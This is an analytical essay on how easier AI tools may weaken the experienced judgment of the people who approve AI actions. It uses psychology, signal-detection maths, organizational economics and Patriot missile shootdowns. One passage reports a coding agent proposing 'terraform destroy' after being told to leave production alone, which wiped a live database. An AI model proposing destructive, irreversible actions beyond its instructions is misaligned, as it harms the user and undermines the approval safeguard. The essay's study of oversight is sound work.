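# Loss of experienced judgment among the people who authorize AI actions

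## What is seasoned judgment, and when does it improve an approval?

Making powerful AI systems easy to use could lead to a loss of experienced judgment among the people who authorize their actions. Many of these systems act only after a person consents. For example, an officer approves a target, a doctor accepts a diagnosis, or a programmer approves changes to a live website by an AI agent, a system that carries out a task by taking many actions itself, such as running commands or editing files. This safeguard depends on the person's ability to tell a good proposal from a bad one. When a system is hard to operate, most people who lack the training can't use it. Once it takes instructions in plain English, almost anyone can approve its actions, and a trained person can do so without using their training.

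Alexey Grigorev, founder of the online course community DataTalks.Club, lost his live database to one such approval, as Nolan (2026) reported in *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database*. He was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to set up a second website. The agent worked through Terraform, a tool that builds and deletes cloud infrastructure and records what it has built in a "state file". Grigorev told Rootly in an interview, *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, that he had moved to a new laptop and left the state file on the old one. Terraform therefore had no record of his existing servers, and the agent began creating them all again. He stopped it, told it to leave the production site alone, and had it delete the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied an archive from the old computer, and the agent unpacked the production state file into its working folder. The agent then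 suggested a shortcut. Instead of deleting items one by one, it would run "terraform destroy", which removes everything in the state file. Grigorev agreed, and the command deleted the database and its nightly backups. Amazon's cloud service still held a hidden copy, which took about a day to restore.

Grigorev was no beginner; he teaches Terraform. In a reply under his own post on alexeyondata, his newsletter, he wrote that he saw the command run and "was fine with it", because he did not know the state files had changed. (He had also switched off the agent's permission prompts, so his consent was a remark in a conversation and not a click on a button.)

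A novice would probably have given the same approval as Grigorev. But he also told Rootly that, working by hand, he would never have unpacked that file there and then run destroy, because he knows exactly what that does. He had the relevant skill but did not use it when he approved the action. Companies sometimes consider it important who approves a change. Fortune (2026) described an email in which an Amazon executive reportedly planned to have more senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes, though Amazon called reports of new approval requirements false.

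### Approvers, operators and four ways to lose judgment

An approver is the person who must consent before an AI system's proposed action takes effect. An operator runs the system from day to day and may also be the approver, as Grigorev was. Larger organizations often split the jobs. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) base their account of human oversight on a similar split. In their hospital example, emergency clinicians perform the task of reading scans with an AI tool, while a senior radiologist oversees them by auditing their decisions. They add that an overseer needs both the understanding to recognize when to step in and the power to do it. According to *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), overseers are typically either experts in the field or people specially trained to detect AI failures. It is unclear whether that will stay true as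 the tools get easier to use.

Seasoned judgment is the ability, gained through long practice with feedback in the same kind of work, to tell good proposals from bad ones. Neither a long career nor skill at a related task guarantees it.

It can go missing from an approval in four ways, which are easy to confuse because all of them end with a bad proposal getting through:

- A downward shift of authority: less experienced people make decisions that more experienced people used to make. Nobody has become worse at anything; the skilled people are simply elsewhere. Engineers told Nolan that companies now hand work that senior engineers normally did to junior or less technical staff, because AI lowers the knowledge the work seems to require.
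- Deskilling: someone who once had a skill loses it through lack of practice.
- Failure to form skill: a beginner never acquires the skill, because AI does the work through which people used to learn it.
- Ceasing to look: the approver, however experienced, stops examining the proposals. One Amazon engineer told Nolan that people lean on AI so heavily that "they stop reviewing the code altogether".

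Two terms describe much of the inattention among approvers. Approval fatigue is the decline in a person's attention when they must review many requests that are nearly all harmless. Automation bias is following a machine's advice, or assuming that nothing is wrong because it gave no warning, when other available evidence shows the machine is wrong.

Grigorev's case fits none of the first three descriptions. He had authority over his own site and years of practice. The last comes closest but doesn't quite fit, because he was watching. He lacked one fact about one file, and he did not check for it.

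### Where experience turns into skill

Psychologists have argued for decades about whether to trust experts' intuitions. Gary Klein, who spent much of his career studying people who make good decisions fast, worked for several years to settle his differences with Daniel Kahneman, who had often documented how professionals go wrong. Their 2009 paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, reports that they were surprised to find they mostly agreed.

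Klein's side of the argument began with a study of how fire commanders choose under time pressure. The commanders usually came up with only one option, not the two that he and his two colleagues had guessed they would compare. A commander recognized a familiar kind of situation, and a plausible action came to mind. He then imagined carrying it out to see whether it would work here. If it would, he acted. If it had a flaw, he modified it, and he moved to the next most plausible option only if he could not easily fix the flaw. Klein calls this a recognition-primed decision. It draws on patterns that the expert often cannot put into words. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could spot infants with life-threatening infections before the blood tests came back positive, but at first they could not say how. Interviewers took them through particular cases and identified a set of cues, some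 of them absent from the medical literature and a few of them the opposite of the signs in adults.

Unlike a fire commander, who recalls an option from memory, an approver receives one from the machine. The approver still has to imagine the proposal carried out and notice when something about the situation does not fit. Kahneman and Klein treat recognizing anomalies as a mark of real expertise, so there is reason to expect experience to help here, but only when the approver can see the anomaly.

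Kahneman and Klein set two conditions for trusting an intuition. First, the environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues, which are things a person could notice that have a stable relationship to what happens next. Second, the person must have had an adequate opportunity to learn those cues through prolonged practice with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal".

An environment can be regular even when individual outcomes are uncertain. Poker is regular in this sense, because good play reliably improves the odds even though any one hand may lose. Stock picking lacks this regularity, since prices already reflect the public information that could have predicted them. Long-range political forecasting lacks it too. In Philip Tetlock's fifteen-year study, highly educated experts forecast no better than untrained newspaper readers. In some environments, experience reinforces mistaken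 judgments. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who had hunches about which patients on his ward would develop typhoid, and tested them by feeling the patients' tongues. His hunches kept coming true because he spread the disease with his unwashed hands.

Many approvals of AI actions concern very regular environments. The state file determines what "terraform destroy" will delete, for example, and a person can learn to check that file. Approvers' feedback looks much worse. An approver who refuses a proposal generally never finds out whether it would have done harm, and one who lets a subtle error through may learn of it months later or never. If so, approving is a poor way to acquire seasoned judgment, and approvers who have it probably got it by doing the work themselves. This is an inference from the two conditions, not a finding, but it matters a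 good deal once AI does most of the work.

Kahneman and Klein make two further points that complicate any plan to put an expert in charge. First, expertise is usually patchy, or "fractionated". Auditors who judge accounts receivable well may be much worse at judging signs of fraud. Similarly, someone can be excellent at writing infrastructure code and mediocre at vetting an agent's running stream of proposals about it. Second, people are bad at sensing where their own skill ends, because a baseless intuition feels the same as a sound one. Confidence is therefore a weak guide to who should approve what. After the loss, Grigorev named his remaining problem as "overconfidence in my Terraform skills".

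### The evidence against experience

There is a large literature in which experienced professionals do badly, and it deserves a proper hearing.

Some of the research compares experts with formulas. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies of human health and behaviour in which clinicians and a statistical rule predicted the same kind of outcome, such as a diagnosis, a suicide attempt or the length of a hospital stay. The rules were about 10% more accurate on average. According to Kahneman and Klein, the rule did better in 63 studies, the clinicians did better in 8, and the two did equally well in 65.

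Clinicians did badly in these studies, but they were compared with a formula, whereas a shift of authority replaces one person with another. As Kahneman and Klein point out, experienced clinicians can beat novices and still lose to a simple equation. They explain that the equations win because most of the tasks were noisy and offered only weak cues, which a formula uses more consistently than a person, who applies them differently from one day to the next. The studies did not show clinicians missing strong, plain signs that the formula picked up.

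The result does bear on whether a person should make a given check at all. Kahneman and Klein give the example of personal loans, where defaults are rare and hard to predict. Lenders now largely use algorithms to approve these loans, and the decisions are faster and fairer. Such an algorithm needs a reliable measure of success, many similar past cases, and conditions that are unlikely to change. All three may be missing when an AI agent does unfamiliar work. Even where an algorithm is better, Kahneman and Klein want people to keep supervising it, and they warn that supervisors grow passive when an algorithm is in charge.

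The other part of the literature is more uncomfortable, because it compares experienced people with less experienced ones. Choudhry, Fletcher and Soumerai (2005), in *Systematic Review*, searched the medical literature from 1966 to mid-2004 for studies that related doctors' age or years in practice to their knowledge or the quality of their care. They found 59 articles with 62 separate evaluations:

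| Performance as years in practice rise | Evaluations |
|---|---|
| Worse on every outcome measured | 32 (52%) |
| Worse on some outcomes, no link on others | 13 (21%) |
| Better at first, then worse | 2 (3%) |
| No link | 13 (21%) |
| Better on some outcomes, no link on others | 1 (2%) |
| Better on every outcome measured | 1 (2%) |

All twelve studies that tested knowledge found older doctors knew less. The strongest study of actual health outcomes covered 39,007 heart-attack patients and 4,546 doctors, and adjusted for how ill the patients were and for the doctors' specialty and caseload. Mortality rose by 0.5% for every year since the doctor had left medical school. (The standard error was 0.27%, so that estimate lies less than two standard errors from zero.)

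The findings of Choudhry and colleagues are strong evidence against using years of service as a stand-in for seasoned judgment, but weaker evidence against seasoned judgment itself. They measured time since graduation, which is different from practice with feedback, and many of the outcomes were about keeping up with new evidence. In one large study, doctors with over twenty years in practice were less likely to prescribe aspirin for stable angina than those with under ten. A doctor who omits the aspirin sees no immediate sign of the mistake, since the benefit shows up only as a difference in rates across many patients. By Kahneman and Klein's account, we shouldn't expect doctors to learn from experience that they should prescribe it. Choudhry and colleagues also counted studies without pooling effect sizes, because the studies used too many different measures.

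Later reviews are more favorable to experience, at least where mistakes are easy to see. *Physicians' clinical experience and its association with healthcare quality* covers 52 studies from 2004 to 2020 and reports no clear link between experience and overall quality, but safer care from more experienced doctors, particularly in surgery. *Physician Age and Patient Outcomes* (Heybati, Jacox and colleagues, 2026) reviews 17 observational studies with 7.3 million patients. Patient mortality was generally lower for older surgeons, but in the three studies of non-surgical care it was lower for younger doctors. All 17 studies had at least a moderate risk of bias, so this contrast is only suggestive. It fits the two conditions if surgeons get faster and clearer feedback than physicians managing long-term illness. An approver's job is mostly to stop harmful actions before they happen, which seems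 closer to the safety outcomes in these reviews than to the tests of up-to-date knowledge.

### Telling good from bad, and being willing to refuse

To stop a bad proposal, an approver has to perceive that it is bad and be willing to act on that perception. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use for any task of picking out a signal from noise, separates these two requirements. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) applies the theory to people checking AI work.

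Suppose every proposal leaves the approver with some degree of suspicion, which is a number on a scale. Good proposals produce suspicion that scatters in a bell curve around 0, with a standard deviation of 1. Bad proposals produce a bell curve of the same width around a higher value, d′ ("d-prime"). An approver with d′ = 0 cannot tell the two apart, and the larger d′ is, the less the curves overlap. The approver refuses whenever suspicion exceeds some threshold, z. The false-alarm rate, the share of good proposals that the approver stops, is the part of the good curve that lies above z, so knowing the false-alarm rate fixes z. The detection rate is the share of bad proposals that the approver stops:

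detection rate = Φ(d′ − z)

Here Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below x. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, z is 1.645. An approver with d′ = 1 then catches Φ(−0.645), or about 26% of bad proposals, and an approver with d′ = 2 catches Φ(0.355), or about 64%. If experience raises d′ from 1 to 2, seasoned judgment lets an approver catch about 38 more of every 100 bad proposals.

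If the better approver becomes reluctant to refuse and stops only 0.1% of good proposals, the threshold rises to 3.09 and the detection rate falls to Φ(−1.09), about 14%.

| | Refuses 5% of good proposals | Refuses 0.1% of good proposals |
|---|---|---|
| d′ = 1 | catches 26% | catches 2% |
| d′ = 2 | catches 64% | catches 14% |

The reluctant expert catches fewer bad proposals than the weaker approver who is willing to say no. Nothing has happened to the expert's skill.

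Reluctance to refuse proposals need not be laziness. If one proposal in a thousand is bad, then 10,000 proposals contain 10 bad ones. An expert who refuses 5% of the good ones stops about 500 harmless actions to catch 6 harmful ones, and colleagues waiting on the work will notice the 500. A more reluctant expert, who refuses 0.1% of the good ones, stops about 10 harmless actions and catches 1 or 2 harmful ones. The best threshold for refusing depends on the payoffs, as *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) sets out, and on how rare bad proposals are. With one bad proposal in a thousand, the reluctant expert's threshold is right if letting a bad action through is roughly 15 times as harmful as blocking a good one. That ratio may be about right for a misnamed file, but it is far too low for a production database.

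Someone who approves a proposal without reading it has a d′ of zero for that proposal, whatever their experience. Suppose an expert with a d′ of 2 and a 5% false-alarm rate reads half the requests and approves the rest unread. Detection falls to 32% and false alarms to 2.5%, which together give a d′ of about 1.5. Inattention can therefore look like lost skill in the statistics. Missing information has a similar effect. Grigorev's d′ for that one command was close to zero because only a file he had not looked at could show whether "destroy" was safe or ruinous.

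An organization can learn little about what has gone wrong from a low detection rate alone. An approver who catches 14% of bad proposals while refusing 0.1% of good ones has a d′ of 2. Another who catches the same 14% but refuses 5% of good ones has a d′ of about 0.56, and distinguishes good proposals from bad only a little better than chance. To tell which kind of approver it has, the organization must count both the bad proposals approved and the good ones refused, but most organizations record only the disasters.

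The two approvers need different remedies. The reluctant expert could go from refusing 14% of bad proposals to refusing 64% without learning anything, if the consequences of refusing were mild enough to make stopping one good proposal in twenty acceptable. With the same encouragement, the unskilled approver would have to refuse about 42% of all good proposals to reach 64%, and no working team would put up with that for long. The unskilled approver needs practice or better information about each proposal, or needs to be replaced.

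## Why would easier tools move decisions to less experienced people?

Organizations rarely ask their most skilled people to approve everything, because those people's time is expensive and most decisions do not need them. Economists who study hierarchies therefore compare the cost of giving a junior the knowledge to settle a matter with the cost of having the junior ask someone senior. Easier tools can lower both costs, so they can move decisions toward either junior or senior people.

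### Knowing the answer or asking for it

The economist Luis Garicano published the standard model of this choice in 2000, and *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization* (Bloom, Garicano and colleagues, 2013) gives a simplified version. Workers face a stream of problems, some common and some rare. They can learn to solve any kind, but learning costs money, and a rare kind costs as much to learn as a common one. They take problems they cannot solve to a manager, who can solve every kind but whose time is expensive. The cheapest arrangement is for workers to learn the common kinds and pass the rare ones up.

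Suppose a junior employee meets 100 problems a month, of five kinds that come up 40, 30, 15, 10 and 5 times. Keeping the junior competent in one kind costs $200 a month, and each question to a senior colleague uses $15 of the senior's time. It pays to learn a kind if asking about it every time would cost more than $200. Asking about the three commonest kinds would cost $600, $450 and $225, so the junior learns those. Asking about the other two would cost only $150 and $75, so the junior passes those 15 problems up. The split changes when either cost falls:

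| | Cost of knowing one kind | Cost of one question | Junior decides | Senior decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $200 | $15 | 85 | 15 |
| Cheaper knowledge | $100 | $15 | 95 | 5 |
| Cheaper communication | $200 | $6 | 40 | 60 |
| Both cheaper | $100 | $6 | 70 | 30 |

In the general model, workers keep learning rarer kinds of problem until

f = a / (h × m)

Here f is how often the rarest kind they have learned comes up, a is the cost of learning one more kind, h is how much of a manager's time one question takes, and m is the cost of that time. In the example, the junior at first learns every kind that comes up more than 200/15, or about 13, times a month. If both costs fell by half, that cutoff would stay the same, so no decisions would move.

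When knowledge is easier to get, each senior person also ends up supporting more juniors, with less time for each. A senior who can answer 150 questions a month can support 10 juniors if each asks 15, and 30 if each asks only 5.

Bloom and colleagues illustrate the two effects with nurses and ambassadors. A nurse with good diagnostic information can now treat many complaints that once needed a doctor. Ambassadors used to decide matters of war and peace because asking the government at home took too long, but now they mostly take instructions.

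In this model, juniors decide more because they know more, and they ask for help whenever a problem is beyond them, so decisions don't get worse. Both assumptions are doubtful when the knowledge comes from an AI tool. The junior may get an answer without gaining any ability to judge it. Juniors also have to recognize that a problem is too hard before they refer it to someone senior, and Kahneman and Klein warned that people are bad at sensing where their own skill ends. A junior who gets a fluent but wrong answer from an AI tool may see no reason to ask anyone.

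### A test in factories

Bloom and colleagues tested the theory on manufacturers. In the summer of 2006, interviewers telephoned plant managers and scored their answers without telling them they were being scored. They asked how much a plant manager could invest without permission from headquarters, and who decided on hiring, new products and marketing. They also asked whether workers or managers set the pace of work and divided up the tasks. The researchers then matched about 1,000 firms in the United States and seven European countries to a commercial database of the technology each firm used.

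Three technologies served as proxies for how easily people could get information and how easily they could consult their superiors. Enterprise resource planning (ERP) software puts a company's orders, stocks, machine failures and finances into one system, so a plant manager can find things out more easily. Software for computer-aided design and manufacturing similarly helps workers on the factory floor get information. Intranets make it easier to consult people higher up.

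Plant managers had about 0.19 standard deviations more autonomy in firms with ERP, and about that much less in firms with intranets. Workers with design and manufacturing software had more say over their work, and their plant managers had more people reporting to them. Workers in firms with intranets had less say, but that difference was not statistically significant.

The evidence is persuasive because ERP was associated with more autonomy for plant managers and intranets with less. If these technologies mainly automated the tasks of people lower down, ERP should have reduced that autonomy. If they mainly helped different units coordinate, intranets should have increased it.

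Firms choose their own software, and those that already trusted their plant managers may have been more interested in ERP. Bloom and colleagues tried to address this problem by using firms' distance from Walldorf, the German town where SAP, the leading ERP vendor, began. Firms farther away were less likely to have ERP, for reasons that presumably had little to do with how they divided up decisions. The estimated effect of ERP grew when the researchers relied only on differences in adoption linked to distance, though they acknowledged that distance predicted adoption less strongly than they would have liked.

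In *Knowledge-based Hierarchies*, Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg reviewed the early empirical work and concluded that it had so far confirmed many of the theory's main implications. The factory study is limited evidence for the question here, though, because plant managers are not novices and the interviewers recorded who made the decisions but not how well they made them.

### AI that advises and AI that acts

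ERP software supplies facts, but a person still has to work out what to do. An AI system can also supply the solution, so it can replace either the junior or the senior. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) adds such a system to Garicano's hierarchy. Each person has a level of knowledge between 0 and 1, equal to the share of problems they can solve alone. Less knowledgeable people become "workers", and more knowledgeable people become "solvers", who help with problems the workers can't solve.

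Firms can then use AI agents, which all have the same level of knowledge. Basic AI knows as much as a worker did before AI arrived, and advanced AI knows as much as a solver did. Autonomous AI can do either job, while non-autonomous AI can only advise. Who ends up deciding depends on which kind of AI firms get:

| Kind of AI | What firms use it for | What happens to people |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous, basic | Routine work | The most knowledgeable solvers supervise AI; some workers become solvers |
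| Autonomous, advanced | Advice, and possibly routine work | The least knowledgeable workers consult AI; some solvers go back to routine work |
| Non-autonomous | Advice, if it is good enough to be worth using | The least knowledgeable workers consult AI instead of a human solver |

Authority shifts to less experienced people most clearly when AI only advises. If a novice can solve 20% of problems alone and an AI adviser can solve 85%, the novice can solve 85% with its help, without involving anyone senior. Ide and Talamàs find that the least knowledgeable people gain most from advisory AI, although the economy as a whole produces more when AI is autonomous.

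In the model, the most knowledgeable people supervise autonomous AI when firms use it as a worker. No human worker in the model knows more than the AI agents do, and a good solver, who helps workers when they get stuck, is worth most with a capable team because its members need help less often. This result is the opposite of the worry that novices will end up supervising AI agents. Basic AI also moves some less knowledgeable people into solver roles, but they help the remaining human workers, not the AI agents.

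However, the expert in charge of AI agents may not see much of what they do. A solver in the model can support 1/(h × (1 − z)) workers, where z is the share of problems each worker solves alone and h is the share of the solver's time that one request takes. With h at one half, as Ide and Talamàs often set it in their illustrations, one person can support 4 agents that solve half their problems alone, 13 agents that solve 85%, or 200 agents that solve 99% and refer only the remaining 1% to the person.

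That would be a sensible use of an expert if the agents escalated everything they were about to get wrong, as they do in the model. The model also assumes that an unsolved problem produces nothing and does no damage, and that firms can see exactly how knowledgeable everyone is. Real approvers are needed because actions can do damage and nobody knows beforehand which ones will. So the model is a better guide to where experts will work than to which mistakes they will catch.

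The evidence on which case applies is thin. Ide and Talamàs cite a study that found postings for entry-level office jobs fell and postings for executives rose after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. They take this as a sign that firms treated AI as a basic worker. They also cite a 2022 survey of lawyers in mergers and acquisitions, in which junior lawyers took on more client contact and legal analysis once AI reviewed the documents. They call this sort of evidence anecdotal.

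### Keeping the right to decide but losing the decision

A decision can also move without anyone changing the rules. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In the paper's model, a boss has the right to choose between projects, and a subordinate investigates them and recommends one. The boss can investigate too. If she finds out what the projects are worth, she picks the one she likes best. If she finds out nothing, she approves the subordinate's recommendation, because a blind choice could turn out very badly, while the subordinate's favorite is, on average, still worth something to her.

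If the boss is informed with probability E and the subordinate with probability e, the subordinate's choice prevails with probability (1 − E) × e. When the boss is informed about 80% of matters and the subordinate about 90%, the subordinate has real authority over 18% of them. If the boss has time to become informed about only 10%, the subordinate's share rises to 81%, even though formal authority has not changed.

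Aghion and Tirole list several things that push real authority downward, including overload, many subordinates, and urgency. A Patriot missile crew with seconds to overrule a computer is an extreme case of urgency. Easier tools could well add to the overload. If the senior in the earlier example has to sign off all the work of 30 juniors instead of 10, each piece gets a third of the attention.

The same reasoning applies to a junior who relies on AI, although Aghion and Tirole did not consider that case. Suppose a senior approver properly investigates 10% of an AI system's proposals, and a junior operator investigates 20% of the rest. The other 72% go through on the system's recommendation alone. Although the company formally has an experienced approver, the system has real authority over most decisions. Replacing the senior approver with a novice would affect only the 10% of proposals that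 the senior investigates.

Approving without looking can be reasonable if the approver cannot tell which proposals are bad and the bad ones are rare enough relative to the harm they do. Aghion and Tirole point out that when some projects would be worse than doing nothing, the boss can instead withhold approval until the subordinate provides evidence that rules those projects out. An approver could likewise refuse any deletion that arrives without a list of what it will delete. The approver would still need to understand the list, but that takes much less work than finding the same facts alone.

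Aghion and Tirole also see an advantage in the boss's loss of control. Subordinates investigate harder when the boss is unlikely to overrule them, because their effort is less likely to be wasted. This may well be true of junior employees, but there is much less reason to expect it of an AI agent. A company that stops checking an agent's proposals may therefore lose control without getting any extra diligence.

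### How much skill the tools replace

Making knowledge easier to get can move authority down only if AI lets less skilled people do work that used to need more skill. There is good evidence from customer support that it can. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,172 support staff while their employer introduced an AI assistant in stages. With the assistant, staff resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled staff became both faster and better, while the most experienced and skilled became slightly faster but did slightly worse work. An earlier version of the paper put the gain for novices at 34%. The paper suggests that the assistant spread the habits of the ablest staff to everyone else.

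The gains were largest for moderately rare problems, which the staff had seldom met but which were common enough in the system's training data. These are roughly the problems that a junior in Garicano's model would pass to someone more senior. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that customers also became less likely to ask for a manager, as one would expect if juniors were settling more problems themselves.

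*Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports on a field experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, where AI assistance shortened customer-service chats and raised customers' ratings. The researchers detected no fall in "customer retrials", however, so faster service and higher ratings do not necessarily mean fewer unsolved problems. They also found signs that the AI disrupted the work of the best performers.

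For AI agents, the largest study so far is Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026). It covers about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026, in which some 235,000 people used Claude Code, the agent that deleted Grigorev's database. Anthropic sells Claude Code. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counted as finished, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run. Choosing to run "terraform destroy" would be an execution decision.

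An AI model read each transcript and rated the user's expertise at that particular task, from novice to expert. An accountant who has never used Python can count as an expert if they know exactly which accounting rules the program must enforce. A model also judged whether each session had succeeded. "Verified success" required hard evidence too, such as passing tests or saved code that matched the work. Anthropic then compared sessions of similar kind, value, subject and date:

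| How sessions ended | Novices | Intermediate users and above |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| At least partial success, in sessions that ran into trouble | 60% | 80–81% |
| Abandoned with no code written, in sessions that ran into trouble | 19% | 5–7% |

Being a programmer mattered less than understanding the task. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else. Each of the ten largest occupational groups came within seven percentage points of the software group, and managers did slightly better than the software group. Novices clearly got less out of the tool, but most of the benefit of expertise came from reaching the intermediate level. A company looking only at these results would have little reason to insist on a software engineer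 or someone with decades of practice.

The ratings are somewhat suspect because a model derived both expertise and success from the same transcript. One sign of expertise was what the user asked the agent to verify, and one sign of success was a passing test. A user who asks for tests can therefore score higher on both, even if the resulting program is no better. This may partly explain why intermediate users lead novices by about two to one on verified success but by much less on partial success. Another sign of expertise was whether the user corrected the agent or the agent corrected the user, which also depends partly on how well the session went. Anthropic acknowledges that it could not see whether anyone later used the code, and that the sessions may be too long and complex for human labels to reliably check the model's ratings.

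Even perfect ratings would not show who makes a good approver. An agent can build the web page the user wanted and pass every test but leave customers' records open to the public, and the session would probably count as a verified success. A study of approval would have to include proposals known to be bad and measure how often each person catches them and how often each person wrongly flags good ones. Experts might do worse on such a test than their success rates imply, because they would have far more to read after each instruction if they wanted to check everything. Anthropic found that a typical instruction from an expert set off about 12 actions and 3,200 words of output, compared with 5 actions and 600 words for a novice.

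### When decisions move up or sideways

Together, these theories predict that decisions will move to less experienced people when AI mainly gives advice, when that advice is easier to get than a senior colleague's attention, and when seniors have too much to review. The first two conditions can lead a firm to reassign formal authority, while an overloaded senior can lose real authority without any reorganization. A firm is also more likely to let juniors go ahead when mistakes are easy to undo. Aghion and Tirole describe an arrangement in which the subordinate acts without prior approval and the boss can step in later at some cost. This arrangement suits edits to a draft document much better than changes to a live database.

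Decisions should move up when AI makes it easier for juniors to ask a senior than to know the answer themselves. If an AI system condenses a junior's problem into a one-page summary, so that a senior can settle it in two minutes, seniors will decide more cases in Garicano's model. They may also instruct AI agents directly, without a junior in between, as Ide and Talamàs's most knowledgeable solvers do. Aghion and Tirole expect bosses to keep authority over matters they already know well, and over those where a subordinate's preferred choice could hurt the rest of the organization. They note that companies have traditionally kept long-term investment and union bargaining at headquarters while leaving purchasing to the divisions. By that logic, a firm might let anyone approve an agent's changes to an internal report but let only a few senior engineers approve changes to its payment system.

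The same AI system can have opposite effects in different places. Ide and Talamàs point out that a system may be basic in a country with a highly educated workforce, where it moves people from routine work into problem-solving, and advanced in a poorer country, where it moves them from problem-solving into routine work. The effects could also differ between a specialist hospital and a rural clinic.

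Authority can also move from people who know the tool to people who know the subject. Anthropic's results fit this better than a shift to novices, since users from other professions did nearly as well as programmers, and management, sales and law were the fastest-growing occupations outside software. The new approver may have decades of experience in their own field but not in judging what the tool does. A lawyer who has an agent search a folder of contracts for missing clauses will probably notice if it flags the wrong clause, but may not notice that its script is overwriting the original files.

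## Did automation put inexperienced crews in charge of missiles and warships?

An organization may hand a decision to junior people because it believes, rightly or wrongly, that a tool has made the decision easier. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, argues in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that the Army was wrong to believe this about Patriot, its main air and missile defense system. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. Hawley had worked on the system since the late 1970s, and he led the Army's later effort to make its crews more vigilant.

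### Consent in one mode, a veto in the other

A Patriot battery's radar detects an object, and its computer classifies the object, for example as an aircraft or a ballistic missile. A crew in a control van watches the results on screens. In semi-automatic mode, the battery fires only if a person authorizes it. In automatic mode, it fires unless a person stops it, so a crew that is not paying attention permits every launch.

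Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates lower down, where the sky is more crowded and the computer is more likely to misidentify objects. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. But in the 1991 Gulf War, crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles, which arrive too fast for people to handle every step of an interception. Hawley says the Army was so pleased with the apparent success that it came to trust the automatic mode far too much.

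### The two shootdowns

Late on March 22, 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending toward its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the British inquiry's findings. A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, was coming straight at them. The computer's criteria for such missiles were broad enough to cover models from all over the world, and the Tornado's descent matched them.

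The battery sent the "friend or foe" signal that a friendly aircraft answers automatically. It got no answer, and the inquiry concluded that the Tornado's equipment had failed without warning the airmen. Nobody had loaded the battery's codes for a second type of friend-or-foe check. The battery's communications gear was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighboring battery and could not see the wider air picture. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen. The inquiry and US Central Command both found that the crew had followed the rules for self-defense, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

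Commanders then wanted a second look before any launch. Units left the system in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. On April 2, two batteries reported an incoming Iraqi missile to their command center, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. There was no missile; Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director at battalion headquarters gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." The director meant only to prepare, but because the batteries were still in automatic mode, carrying out the order allowed the system to fire. The interceptor searched for a ballistic missile with its own seeker, found a Navy F/A-18 instead, and killed the pilot.

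Hawley thinks the director either didn't know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure, and so approved a launch without realizing it. An Army board of inquiry recommended a reprimand for failing to abort the interception after launch, which Hawley considers unfair hindsight.

The two batteries' reports may also have looked like stronger evidence than they were. *Machine Failing*, Jeffrey Ding's analysis of how software contributes to military accidents, cites an explanation in which Patriot radars close to each other produced false missile tracks when they followed the same aircraft. If that is right, the second report came from the same fault as the first and did not independently confirm it.

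US Patriot units fired on 11 targets during the war. Nine were ballistic missiles and two were friendly aircraft, so 18% of the engagements were friendly fire. That is a terrible rate, but it doesn't measure how well the crews told friend from foe. A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 coalition flights, or more than 4,000 for every enemy missile that Patriot engaged. The two shootdowns amount to about one per 20,000 flights. When nearly everything in the sky is friendly, even a very accurate classifier will sometimes label a friendly aircraft as hostile, and the crew has to catch the error. The public accounts don't include how many false alarms the crews caught, so outsiders can't calculate their detection rate.

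### Were the crews inexperienced?

Hawley says, without giving figures, that after the 1991 war the Army staffed its Patriot crews with less experienced people and gave individuals and crews less training. In an unpublished 1992 paper, he had warned against relying on the automatic mode. One of the Army's investigators later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened in 2003.

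His earlier report for the laboratory, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), supports part of this claim. MANPRINT is the Army's program for designing systems around the people who use them. The report draws on the classified findings of the Army's board of inquiry. It describes inexperienced people in key posts at the battery and the battalion, but attributes this to the branch's "traditional" assignment practices. If they were traditional, they may well have predated 1991. The board also criticized training that consisted of "rote drills" and called Patriot too lethal for "crews trained to such a limited standard".

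There are figures on how low that standard was. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006), in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, compared the time people needed to qualify for similar jobs:

| Job | Time to qualify |
|---|---|
| US Patriot control officer | About 8 months |
| US Patriot control assistant (enlisted) | About 9 months |
| Israeli Patriot control officer | At least 31 months |
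| US air traffic controller, en route | 28–40 months |

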